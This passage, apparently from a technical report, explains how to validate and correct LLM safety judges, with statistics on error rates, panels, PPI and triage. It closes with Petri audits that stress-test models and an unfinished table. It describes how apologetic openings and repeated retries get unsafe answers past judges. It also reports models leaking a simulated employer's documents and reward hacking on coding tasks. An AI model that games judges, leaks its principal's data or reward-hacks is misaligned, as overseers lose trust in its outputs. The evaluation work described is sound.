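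The same thing happens in the other direction when a system uses the judge as a gate. Suppose the medicines assistant submits each draft answer to the judge and writes a new one if the judge flags it, up to a limit of 20 drafts. On some questions every draft is unsafe. The judge misses 10% of unsafe answers, so the probability that at least one of 20 drafts gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. On these questions, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 per draft has only a 12% chance of blocking all 20 unsafe drafts.

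Training a target on a judge's verdicts is a more gradual form of selection. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o score several candidate answers to each harmful request, trained the model to prefer the ones with lower harm scores, and also named GPT-4o as the judge for the final evaluation. The model presumably became safer, but training also rewards harmful answers that GPT-4o fails to recognise, and those answers count as improvements when GPT-4o is also the evaluator. When they reworded the judge prompt, the new scores for full answers correlated with the original ones at only 0.67, so some of what the model learned may have been specific to one wording.

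*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes one comparison that may show the effect of selection. On Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's area under the curve was lowest (0.48) for an attack that uses a judge's scores to steer its search, and highest (0.64) for the version of that attack without this feedback. The comparison covers one judge and one target, so it is only suggestive.

A team can use one judge for selection and another for measurement, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. The StrongREJECT filter and the four other judges evidently made many of the same mistakes. It is safer to label some outputs after the selection or training, because earlier labels can't reveal the errors that the process favours.

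### Sensitivity to surface features

Features unrelated to harm can mislead a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites two 2025 studies of this problem. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that adding an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Eiras and colleagues, in *Know Thy Judge*, tested changes of style, which can make safety judges miss considerably more harmful responses.

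The 98% figure is the most extreme case, and newer judges may be less easily swayed. The 2026 formatting tests by Dev and colleagues were too small to show whether they are.

An apology might lead a judge to rate an unsafe response as safe, because most refusals begin with one and the judge can learn to treat "I'm sorry" as a sign of safety. For example, a medicines assistant might say that it is sorry and can't give medical advice, then add that most adults take four tablets at once, which could be a dangerous overdose.

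A bias like this also makes comparisons between targets unfair. Suppose assistant B opens every answer with an apology, and this lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.60 while its specificity stays at 0.95. If 3% of B's answers are unsafe, the judge flags

0.60 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97 = 6.7%.

Assistant A doesn't apologise, and 2% of its answers are unsafe. The judge flags 90% of the unsafe answers and 5% of the safe ones, so it flags 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7% of A's answers overall. It also flags 6.7% of Assistant B's answers, even though B gives unsafe answers 1.5 times as often as A.

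To test for this, the team can take 50 unsafe answers that the judge catches, add an apology to the start of each, and count how many the judge now passes. The team can do the same with other features of the answers from the targets it plans to compare, such as headings, disclaimers or a cheerful tone. This is the earlier paraphrase test, with edits chosen to match real differences between targets.

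### Panels of judges

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) uses a majority vote of three judges to label model responses from before and after a safety patch. Such a vote removes an error that only one judge makes, but keeps any error that most of the panel shares.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that its four judges often made the same errors. One judge's accuracy was 54% overall but only 17% on responses that the other three got wrong. For two other judges, accuracy fell from 59% to 30% and from 51% to 23%. On 971 responses, at most one judge was right. If these came from the same balanced set of 2,746 responses, they make up 35% of it, whereas four judges with independent errors and the reported average accuracy would produce about 22% to 27%.

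On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still mostly wrong. The filter explains part of this, since one judge had already rated every response as harmful. Even so, a team can't treat a unanimous verdict as correct without checking it.

Voting can even increase errors when each judge is usually wrong about a certain kind of item. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* describes such a case from a group at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school students, and the same models judged whether the feedback was valid. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The best judge at catching invalid feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of it but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

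Suppose each of the 14 judges catches 25% of invalid feedback, wrongly flags 4% of valid feedback, and errs independently. Then the rule for combining them matters more than their number:

| Rule | Invalid feedback caught | Valid feedback wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 25% | 4% |
| At least 8 of 14 flag it | 1% | almost none |
| At least 4 of 14 flag it | 48% | 0.2% |

The study's real judges did not err independently, but the pattern was similar. AICET measured the largest error in the estimated quality of any one model, which was 17.6% at worst without a panel, 14.8% with a majority vote, and 2.8% with a "minority veto", in which four flags out of 14 were enough to reject the feedback. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs were malformed or missing, which disrupted the majority vote much more than the veto.

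A regression that estimated each judge's bias from human labels reduced the largest error to 1.2%. It needed labelled feedback from five of the models, which took about 200 hours of work. That is a substantial amount of work, but it shows how often each judge is wrong and in which direction, which a vote does not.

The threshold of four flags suits judges that are too lenient. The study tested it only on code feedback, so it does not show that four is right for other tasks. A veto would do harm with judges that raise too many false alarms, as happened on the filtered attack responses. If the medicines team used three judges like its present one and let any single flag count, it would flag about 14% of safe transcripts instead of 5%, assuming independent errors. On 99,000 safe live transcripts, that means about 14,100 false alarms rather than 4,950. A team should therefore measure sensitivity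 and specificity for the whole panel, with its voting rule, as if it were a single judge.

### Testing each expected shift

The medicines team can turn all this into a short procedure.

1. **List the shifts it expects.** These might include new languages, longer conversations, a new version of the assistant, newly licensed drugs and users who try to get around the safeguards. The list should also include any selection, such as retries or training on the judge's verdicts.
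2. **Collect transcripts for each one.** They should come from the assistant the team actually runs. Where the system selects outputs, the team samples from the selected ones.
3. **Label a small set per group.** The pharmacists label blind, as before, and the set includes transcripts that the judge passed.
4. **Report the worst group next to the average.** The team decides beforehand how low sensitivity or specificity may fall before it stops relying on the judge for that group.

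With 50 unsafe transcripts per group, the sensitivities might look like this:

| Group | Unsafe transcripts caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| Other languages | 44 of 50 | 88% | 76% to 94% |
| Long conversations | 42 of 50 | 84% | 71% to 92% |
| Attempts to get around safeguards | 28 of 50 | 56% | 42% to 69% |
| All groups | 160 of 200 | 80% | |

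The average of 80% describes none of the groups well. If the team weighted the groups by their share of unsafe live transcripts, and ordinary questions made up 90% of these, the average would be about 91%, which would almost hide the problem. A user who wants an unsafe answer can choose the kind of conversation in which the judge is weakest, so the share of such conversations may grow.

The lowest of several figures tends to be low partly by chance. If the true sensitivity were 90% in all four groups, the lowest measured figure would still average about 86%. Chance could easily explain the figure for long conversations in the table, but not the 28 out of 50. The team should label more transcripts from a weak group before rewriting the judge's prompt because of it.

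Shifts can also combine. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and on 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Each figure is probably based on between 100 and 150 responses, so some of the difference may be chance, but a team can't assume that an attack affects the judge equally on every target. If the medicines team expects attacks on a new version of its assistant, it should label that version's responses to attacks rather than rely on results for attacks on the old version and ordinary questions to the new one.

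If a group falls below the limit, the pharmacists can read its transcripts themselves. If there are too many to read, the team can leave the group out of its reported unsafe rate and state the omission next to the figure.

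## Correcting a judge's counts and stating the uncertainty

The medicines judge flags 5,850 of the 100,000 live transcripts, or 5.85%. Only 1% are unsafe, but the team doesn't know that. If it reports the flagged share as the unsafe rate, it will overstate the problem almost sixfold. Grading more transcripts won't help, because the judge would flag about 5.85% of the next million too.

If 1% of transcripts are unsafe, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 will flag about 5.85% of them. Unsafe transcripts make up only 0.90 points of that share, and false alarms make up the other 4.95. The judge also misses 0.10 points of unsafe transcripts, so it overstates the unsafe rate by 4.85 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the true share at which the two kinds of error cancel. For this judge it is one third,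 so the judge overstates the unsafe rate when the true share is lower and understates it when the share is higher.

High agreement with the experts does little to prevent a judge from overstating a rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge with raw agreement r can overstate a rate by as much as 1 − r. The medicines judge agrees with the truth on 94.95% of live transcripts, so its rate could be off by at most 5.05 percentage points, and the actual error is 4.85 points.

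### Solving for the true share

In the earlier formula for the flagged share, the only unknown is the true share (the prevalence), so the team can solve for it. With the terms collected, the formula is

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the bracket gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

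Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the medicines judge it gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, which is 1%.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to safety, in which case no correction is possible.

The formula returns a negative share whenever the judge flags fewer items than its false-alarm rate predicts, as happened with the MLCommons error rates. A slightly negative result can be due to chance, but a clearly negative one means the error rates from the labelled set don't hold for the new data. Software usually replaces a negative result with zero, so the team should keep the original figure as well.

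### How uncertain the corrected share is

The 1% looks precise, but the team knows the judge's error rates only from 400 labelled transcripts. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

where p is the flagged share, θ the corrected share, n the number of live transcripts, Sp and Se the specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of safe and unsafe items in the validation set. Each of the three terms comes from one of the estimates:

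| Estimate | Based on | 95% margin from this source alone | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 100,000 live transcripts | ±0.17 points | 0.4% |
| Specificity | 300 safe items | ±2.87 points | 99.6% |
| Sensitivity | 100 unsafe items | ±0.07 points | 0.1% |

The total margin is ±2.9 points, so the interval runs from −1.9% to 3.9%, or from 0% to 3.9% without the impossible negative values. The team can't tell whether the assistant is perfectly safe or gives unsafe answers almost four times as often as estimated.

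Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because 99% of the transcripts are safe and even a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to all of them. The judge flagged 15 of the 300 safe validation items. If it had flagged 18, the corrected share would have been −0.2%, and if it had flagged 12, it would have been 2.2%. Adding live transcripts or unsafe validation items would barely change the interval. To halve the margin, the pharmacists would have to label about 1,200 safe transcripts instead of 300.

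The interval also assumes that the pharmacists' labels are right, that the items are independent, and that the judge's error rates are the same on live traffic as in the validation set. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true uncertainty is larger.

### What the correction achieves in tests

For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one imaginary success and one failure to the counts used to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the flagged count. They also shift the interval's centre slightly. For the medicines judge, the adjusted interval is 0% to 3.5%.

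A simulation tested the correction on a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It covered 21 true shares from 0% to 100%, with 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. An interval around the raw share almost never contained the true share, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. This confirms the algebra, but the simulated judge had the same error rates on the labelled items as on the test items, and a real team can't assume that.

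They then estimated how often each of six older models wins on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. They used a tenth of the human votes as the labelled set and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were wide, spanning 18 to 27 points.

This noise can spoil a ranking that was already right. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rates put all six models in the correct order in 86 of 100 trials, but the corrected rates did so in only 46. With Gemini 3 Flash, the correction increased the number of correctly ordered trials from 0 to 37. When Lee and colleagues raised the labelled portion to 40% of the votes, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, increasing its number from 61 to 75.

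Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between the classes. The team first labels a small pilot, such as ten items of each class, to get rough error rates. In the medicines example, the rule then becomes

safe labels / unsafe labels = (1 / flagged share − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)],

which is about 11 to 1. Of 400 labels, 368 would go to safe transcripts and 32 to unsafe ones, and the margin would shrink from ±2.9 to ±2.6 points. That is a modest gain, and 32 unsafe transcripts would tell the team much less about how many unsafe answers its judge misses. The rule suits a team that wants only the rate.

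A team with a fixed budget could also ignore the judge, label a random sample of live transcripts and report the unsafe share directly. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the random sample. By their formula, the medicines judge meets it only if between about 7.6% and 86.5% of transcripts are unsafe. If 1% are unsafe, the correction needs almost seven times as many labels as the random sample for the same precision. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

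### One set of error rates for several targets

A team that compares assistants will be tempted to label one assistant's answers and use the resulting error rates for all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. With shared error rates, the false-alarm terms cancel and the corrected difference between two targets is

difference in flagged shares / J.

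The correction therefore widens the raw difference but can't change its direction, so if the raw counts put the two targets in the wrong order, the corrected ones will too. For example, assistant B's apologetic openings lower the judge's sensitivity to 0.60. The judge flags 6.70% of assistant A's answers and 6.65% of B's. Correcting both with the same error rates gives 2.0% and 1.9%, but the true rates are 2% and 3%.

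Fiedler found a more extreme case with real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the benchmark's answer key. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's responses and applied them to both models, then repeated the analysis with separate labels for each model.

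| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting with shared error rates turned a lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 33, with an interval far from the true difference. Separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++, explained in the next part, was the only method that got the direction right, but it overstated the lead. Fiedler split the questions into labelled and test items at random only once, so chance may explain part of that.

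Fiedler proposes two diagnostics. The first is J for each target, reported with an interval, because a small J magnifies every error in the correction. The second is ΔJ, the difference in J between the targets. Both showed a clear problem in biology, where J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ excluded zero.

A reassuring diagnostic result is weaker evidence than a worrying one. On mathematics questions, the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which is compatible with equal error rates. The two models were practically tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0). Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warning signals and advises teams to weaken their claims when the diagnostics look bad, rather than choose the estimator whose result they like best.

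ΔJ has another weakness when failures are rare, because it adds changes in sensitivity and specificity that can cancel. Suppose two assistants both have a true unsafe rate of 1%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.95 for the first and 0.91 and 0.94 for the second. J is 0.85 for both, so ΔJ is zero. But the judge flags 6.85% of the second assistant's answers, and the shared correction turns that into 2.2%, more than double the true rate. A safety team should therefore also compare the specificities directly.

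Error rates can also vary within one target's answers. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping the answers, for example by length, correcting each group with its own error rates and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into a constrained maximum likelihood estimate, and has a stratified version for judges that are better on some outputs than on others. But each extra group needs its own labels.

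### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction needs the judge's error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure the judge's overcount directly instead. The method, often shortened to PPI, has three steps:

1. The judge grades a large number of live transcripts, which gives a flagged share.
2. Experts label a small random sample of the same traffic, and the judge grades that sample too.
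3. The team calculates how far the judge's share exceeds the experts' share in the sample, and subtracts this excess from the flagged share in step 1.

The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (judge − expert) / n + variance of the judge's verdicts / N),

where n is the number of labelled transcripts and N the number of unlabelled ones.

The basic method requires the labelled and unlabelled transcripts to come from the same population. The judge must also be fixed independently of these data, so a team can't tune the judge's prompt on the labels and then use the same labels for the correction.

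The medicines team's validation set fails the first requirement, because 25% of its items are unsafe. The judge flagged 26.25% of all the items in the set, 1.25 points too many, so PPI would lower the 5.85% only to 4.6%, when the true rate is 1%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gets this case right because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of unsafe items. Lee and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation where the labelled set had a different true share from the test set. Of the estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased.

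The advantage reverses when the judge's error rates change. If a new drug makes the judge raise more false alarms, correcting with the old error rates gives the wrong answer. A fresh random sample of live traffic includes the additional false alarms, so PPI subtracts them.

Suppose the pharmacists label 2,000 random live transcripts. They find 24 unsafe (1.2%), and the judge flags 130 (6.5%), which is 5.3 points too high. PPI subtracts this excess from the judge's flag rate on all traffic, giving 5.85% − 5.3% = 0.55%. This is a poor estimate. By chance, the share of flagged transcripts was 0.65 points higher in the sample than in the traffic as a whole. PPI subtracts all 0.65 points from the experts' 1.2%, as if every extra flagged transcript were unsafe, even though about 85% of this judge's flags are false alarms.

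Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a tuning factor, λ, that controls how much weight the verdicts get:

estimate = experts' share in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the traffic − flagged share in the sample)

This is ordinary PPI when λ is 1, and the judge's verdicts have no effect when λ is 0. The λ that gives the most precise estimate depends on how well the verdicts predict the truth. For the medicines judge it is about 0.15, roughly the difference between the judge's precision (15.4%) and its false omission rate (0.1%). The estimate is then 1.2% − 0.15 × 0.65%, or 1.1%.

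With 2,000 labels, the standard error is 0.22 points for the experts' labels alone, 0.50 for ordinary PPI and 0.21 for PPI++. Without the tuning factor, a judge with many false alarms makes the estimate much less precise than using no judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) correctly states that poor predictions leave the conclusions valid, but its claim that they merely fail to improve efficiency does not hold for PPI without the tuning factor.

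### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Even with the best λ, the medicines judge hardly helps. Dorner and colleagues show that this is a general limit and not a flaw in PPI++. They express the benefit as a factor by which the judge multiplies the value of each expert label, and prove that it can't exceed

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. More unlabelled transcripts can't raise this ceiling. For the medicines judge on live traffic, ρ² is 0.13 and the factor is 1.15, so 2,000 labels are worth at most about 2,300.

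Their main result is that the factor is at most 2 under these conditions:

- Each output is either right or wrong (here, safe or unsafe), and so is the judge's verdict on it.
- The experts label an independent random sample from the population whose rate the team wants to know, and the judge's other verdicts come from that population too.
- The estimator is unbiased, and it uses only the labels and the verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the content of each prompt.
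- The judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% and no higher than the target's true score, which here is the share of safe answers.

Dorner and colleagues describe the last condition as the case where a new model is better at its task than the judge. In safety work, it means that the judge's raw agreement is no better than that of a constant judge that calls every answer safe, because the constant judge's agreement equals the share of safe answers. When failures are rare, most judges meet this condition, including the medicines judge.

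The limit need not apply to a judge that raises almost no false alarms. Judge B from the earlier comparison caught only 75% of unsafe transcripts but flagged no safe ones. If that held on live traffic, its agreement would be 99.75%, and each label would be worth almost four labels used without the judge. B would be the better judge for estimating a rate, although it misses more unsafe answers.

In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, an older set of exam questions, Dorner and colleagues saw factors above 2 only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. They also proved a slightly weaker version of the limit for judges that give continuous scores.

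### Choosing which transcripts to label

The limit applies to random samples, but the medicines team can save far more than half of the labels if it stratifies its sample by the judge's verdict, as described earlier.

Suppose the team wants a standard error of 0.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%.

| Plan | Labels needed | What the team must have or assume beforehand |
|---|---|---|
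| Rogan-Gladen with a separate labelled set | about 66,000 | Error rates that hold on live traffic, and a practically unlimited number of verdicts |
| Random sample, judge ignored | about 9,900 | Nothing about the judge |
| Sample by verdict, in proportion | about 8,600 | A verdict on every transcript |
| Sample by verdict, best allocation | about 2,700 | A verdict on every transcript, and rough values for precision and the false omission rate |

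For a random sample, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n, so n is 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001², or 9,900.

Sampling by verdict divides the traffic into 5,850 flagged transcripts, of which 900 (15.4%) are unsafe, and 94,150 unflagged ones, of which 100 (0.106%) are unsafe. In a proportional sample, 5.85% of the labels go to flagged transcripts. The number needed is then

(0.0585 × 0.154 × 0.846 + 0.9415 × 0.00106 × 0.99894) / 0.001²,

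which is about 8,600. The saving of 13% is the same as with PPI++ because both methods use the verdicts in the same way, to remove the part of the sampling error that comes from drawing too many or too few flagged transcripts.

A proportional sample spends 94% of its labels on unflagged transcripts, which are nearly all safe. The best allocation gives each group labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, √(q(1 − q)), where q is the unsafe share in the group. This product is 0.0585 × 0.361 = 0.0211 for the flagged group and 0.9415 × 0.0326 = 0.0307 for the unflagged group. The total number of labels is the square of their sum divided by the square of the target standard error:

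(0.0211 + 0.0307)² / 0.001² ≈ 2,700.

About 1,090 labels go to flagged transcripts and 1,590 to unflagged ones. At three minutes each, that is 135 hours of a pharmacist's time, compared with 495 for the random sample. The saving is a factor of 3.7, which doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues because the labelled transcripts are no longer a simple random sample. (All these figures ignore a small gain from labelling a noticeable fraction of the 100,000.)

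The best allocation depends on the two unsafe shares that the team wants to estimate, so the team needs rough values first. It can get them from the validation set's error rates and a guess at the prevalence, or from a pilot of a few hundred labels. The split doesn't have to be exact, since an even split between the groups would need about 2,800 labels instead of 2,700. The total number of labels needed depends more on these starting values. If the judge's sensitivity on live traffic were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the same 2,700 labels would give a standard error of 0.12 points. The estimate would still be unbiased, because it comes from labels on live transcripts and doesn't use the assumed error rates.

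As in the smaller stratified sample, the weak point is the unflagged group. Among 1,590 unflagged transcripts, the pharmacists will find fewer than two unsafe ones on average, and about 18% of the time they will find none. If they find none, the estimate will be about 0.9% and the usual formula will give a standard error of 0.06 points, as if the judge were known to have missed nothing. The team then needs an upper bound designed for samples with no failures, and it should put any spare labels into the unflagged group. If the traffic and the judge stay the same, it can also combine several months of samples, since three months would yield about five unsafe transcripts that the judge missed.

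## Using a judge for triage and exploration

The medicines team knows from the corrected rate roughly how many of its 100,000 live transcripts are unsafe, but not which ones. The pharmacists would need 5,000 hours to read them all at three minutes each. If they read only the 5,850 that the judge flags, they would need about 290 hours and would find 900 of the 1,000 unsafe ones. A random selection of the same size would contain about 58 unsafe transcripts.

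At a precision of 15.4%, a pharmacist reads six or seven flagged transcripts for each unsafe one. The pharmacist decides each case, so the evidence for a confirmed case is the transcript, not the judge's verdict. Anyone can check a confirmed case by comparing the dose in the transcript with the licensed maximum, without knowing the judge's error rates.

The 100 unsafe transcripts among the 94,150 unflagged ones get no such check, so a judge used for triage needs high sensitivity more than high precision. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in Google's Gemini models, shows how easily a team could pick the wrong kind of judge. It compared its judge with human ratings of 73 responses. Kappa was 0.78 and the judge raised no false alarms, but it missed 3 of the 9 sycophantic responses. Someone who read only the flagged responses would have seen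 no mistakes. With only nine sycophantic responses, the 95% interval for sensitivity is wide (35% to 88%), and the raters were not independent of the author.

A judge can also be useless for triage on a single criterion. In the Rwandan study, this was true of nearly all the judges when they assessed demographic bias.

### A procedure for triage

1. The team chooses a threshold from the reading time it has and the cost of a miss.
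2. The pharmacists read the flagged transcripts and give each one their own label.
3. They also read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.
4. From that sample, the team calculates how many unsafe transcripts the judge may have missed.
5. The team uses the misses to improve the rubric.
6. It validates the revised judge on fresh labels before relying on it.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the judge returns a score, and the current threshold gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. For the other rows of the table, suppose also that the scores of safe and unsafe transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width.

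| Threshold | Flagged | Unsafe among them | Precision | Unsafe missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,716 | 726 | 42% | 274 | 86 hours |
| Current | 5,850 | 900 | 15% | 100 | 293 hours |
| Loose | 10,850 | 950 | 9% | 50 | 543 hours |
| Very loose | 20,781 | 981 | 5% | 19 | 1,039 hours |

Each step down takes more work and finds fewer additional unsafe answers. Going from strict to current takes about 1.2 hours of reading per additional unsafe answer, going from current to loose takes 5 hours, and going from loose to very loose takes about 16.

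The team has to decide how much time it would spend to find one more unsafe answer. If it would spend up to ten hours, it should choose the loose threshold from this table. Ten hours is enough to read 200 transcripts, so with that limit a transcript is worth reading if its chance of being unsafe is above 1 in 200. A team whose assistant can cause deaths might well accept 16 hours for each one.

Often the reading time is fixed instead. With 200 hours, the pharmacists can read the 4,000 highest-scoring transcripts, which would include about 860 unsafe ones. They should set aside part of that time for the unflagged sample.

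A judge that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has no threshold to move. The team can change the judge's prompt to ask for a score, but must then validate the judge again.

### Sampling the unflagged transcripts

The pharmacists may read a sample of unflagged transcripts and find nothing unsafe. To see what this rules out, suppose a share q of all unflagged transcripts is unsafe. The chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper limit on the false omission rate:

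upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If the sample does contain unsafe transcripts, the team can use the exact binomial limit, which most statistics software provides. Multiplying the limit by 94,150 gives the largest plausible number of misses. The team can combine that number with the 900 unsafe transcripts the pharmacists have confirmed among the flagged ones to get a lower limit on sensitivity.

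| Unflagged transcripts read | Unsafe ones found | Upper limit on false omission rate | Misses, at most | Sensitivity, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% | 935 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | 282 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.47% | 446 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 94 | 91% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 243 | 79% |

Even if a sample of 300 contains no unsafe answers, the judge could still have missed half of all unsafe answers. At a true rate of about 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 will contain three unsafe transcripts on average. The team can then claim a sensitivity of at least 79%. Reading the sample will take 150 hours, about half as long as reading all the flags.

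Lawyers use the same check when they search a large collection of documents for those relevant to a case. Software ranks or classifies the documents, and people review the ones it marks as likely relevant. The reviewers then read a random sample of the discarded documents. They call the share of relevant documents in this sample the elusion rate, another name for the false omission rate. If the rate is too high, or the sample contains something important, they review more documents.

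A low elusion rate is weak evidence when relevant documents are rare. In the medicines example, a judge that flagged 5,850 transcripts at random would still leave a discard pile that is 99% safe. The team should therefore convert the rate into a number of missed transcripts and compare it with the number found.

Each miss can also help the team find what is wrong with the judge. If all three missed transcripts leave out a warning about pregnancy, the team can add that case to the rubric. The revised judge can regrade all the stored transcripts at little cost, and the pharmacists then read the ones it newly flags. But a judge whose rubric was revised around three misses may catch those three and few others, so the team has to test it on a fresh sample.

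### How Petri searches for unknown behaviours

Exploration often starts without any suitable transcripts, so a tool has to create them. In Petri, a model called the auditor does this by conversing with the target. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, part of the tool's current documentation, explains the process:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario. In one example, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode and tries to get the target to support destructive plans.
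2. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, invents any tools the scenario needs, and sends the first message.
3. The target replies, and the auditor decides how to continue. It can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach, and the target keeps no memory of the abandoned branch.
4. The judge reads the finished transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each dimension, such as deception of the user. It has to justify each score and cite the messages it relies on.
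5. People sort the transcripts by score and read the worst ones.

A case from the first release of Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) shows how a flag can lead to a finding. Researchers noticed that some targets tried to leak evidence of a simulated employer's wrongdoing. They read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, listed four factors that might explain the behaviour, and varied each in controlled tests. Some models attempted a leak even when the company was only dumping clean water into the ocean and its documents described this as harmless.

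Those tests counted transcripts that the judge had scored 9 or 10, so the measured rates depend on the judge. But anyone can confirm that the behaviour exists without relying on the judge, because the attempt is visible in the transcripts.

Anthropic says Petri's main value is its speed and breadth, and that it "is not a substitute for careful human review". In January 2026, version 2.0 added 70 seed instructions and more realistic scenarios. Later that year, Anthropic released version 3.0 and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The new version lets users change the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish can run an audit with the system prompt and surrounding software that a model has in real use.

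### How far people can rely on Petri's judge

Anthropic calls the default judge "useful for initial screening" and warns that it may miss subtle misalignment and flag harmless behaviour. The 2025 announcement doesn't report how well the judge agrees with human ratings. Anthropic recommends that users calibrate the judge on a small set of transcripts they have read themselves.

The closest figure comes from Bloom, a related tool that Anthropic built to measure one chosen behaviour. After finalizing the judge's set-up, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025, *Bloom*) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 means the same order), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores, which suits a search where people read the highest-scoring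 transcripts first.

That is encouraging, but the 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, or about three each, so a judge could do poorly on one behaviour without lowering the correlation much. The labellers had also built the tool. Petri's judge uses a different prompt and scores different transcripts, so a team that uses Petri still needs its own labels.

Petri's judges are also fairly noisy. In preliminary experiments, when the same judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic argues that some variation is useful in exploration because it makes a judge less likely to consistently underrate a whole group of important transcripts. This is true if a behaviour appears in several transcripts or the judge grades each one more than once, but if it appears in a single transcript graded once, noise can only make the ranking less reliable.

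Some judges also rank transcripts poorly. Anthropic advises against using o4-mini as the only judge, partly because it tends to give either a 1 or a 10. If 300 transcripts all score 10, reviewers who have time to read only 50 can't use the scores to choose which ones.

### The auditor's context changes the findings

What Petri finds also depends on the auditor. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found this in *Audit tools of the trade* when they varied the information the auditor received. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. The targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, worked as coding agents. Each auditor received either no extra material, an open-source codebase for inspiration, or transcripts of the target's performance on a related benchmark.

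The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. The table shows average scores on Petri's 1-to-10 scale, from three judges and about 20 audits per cell.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
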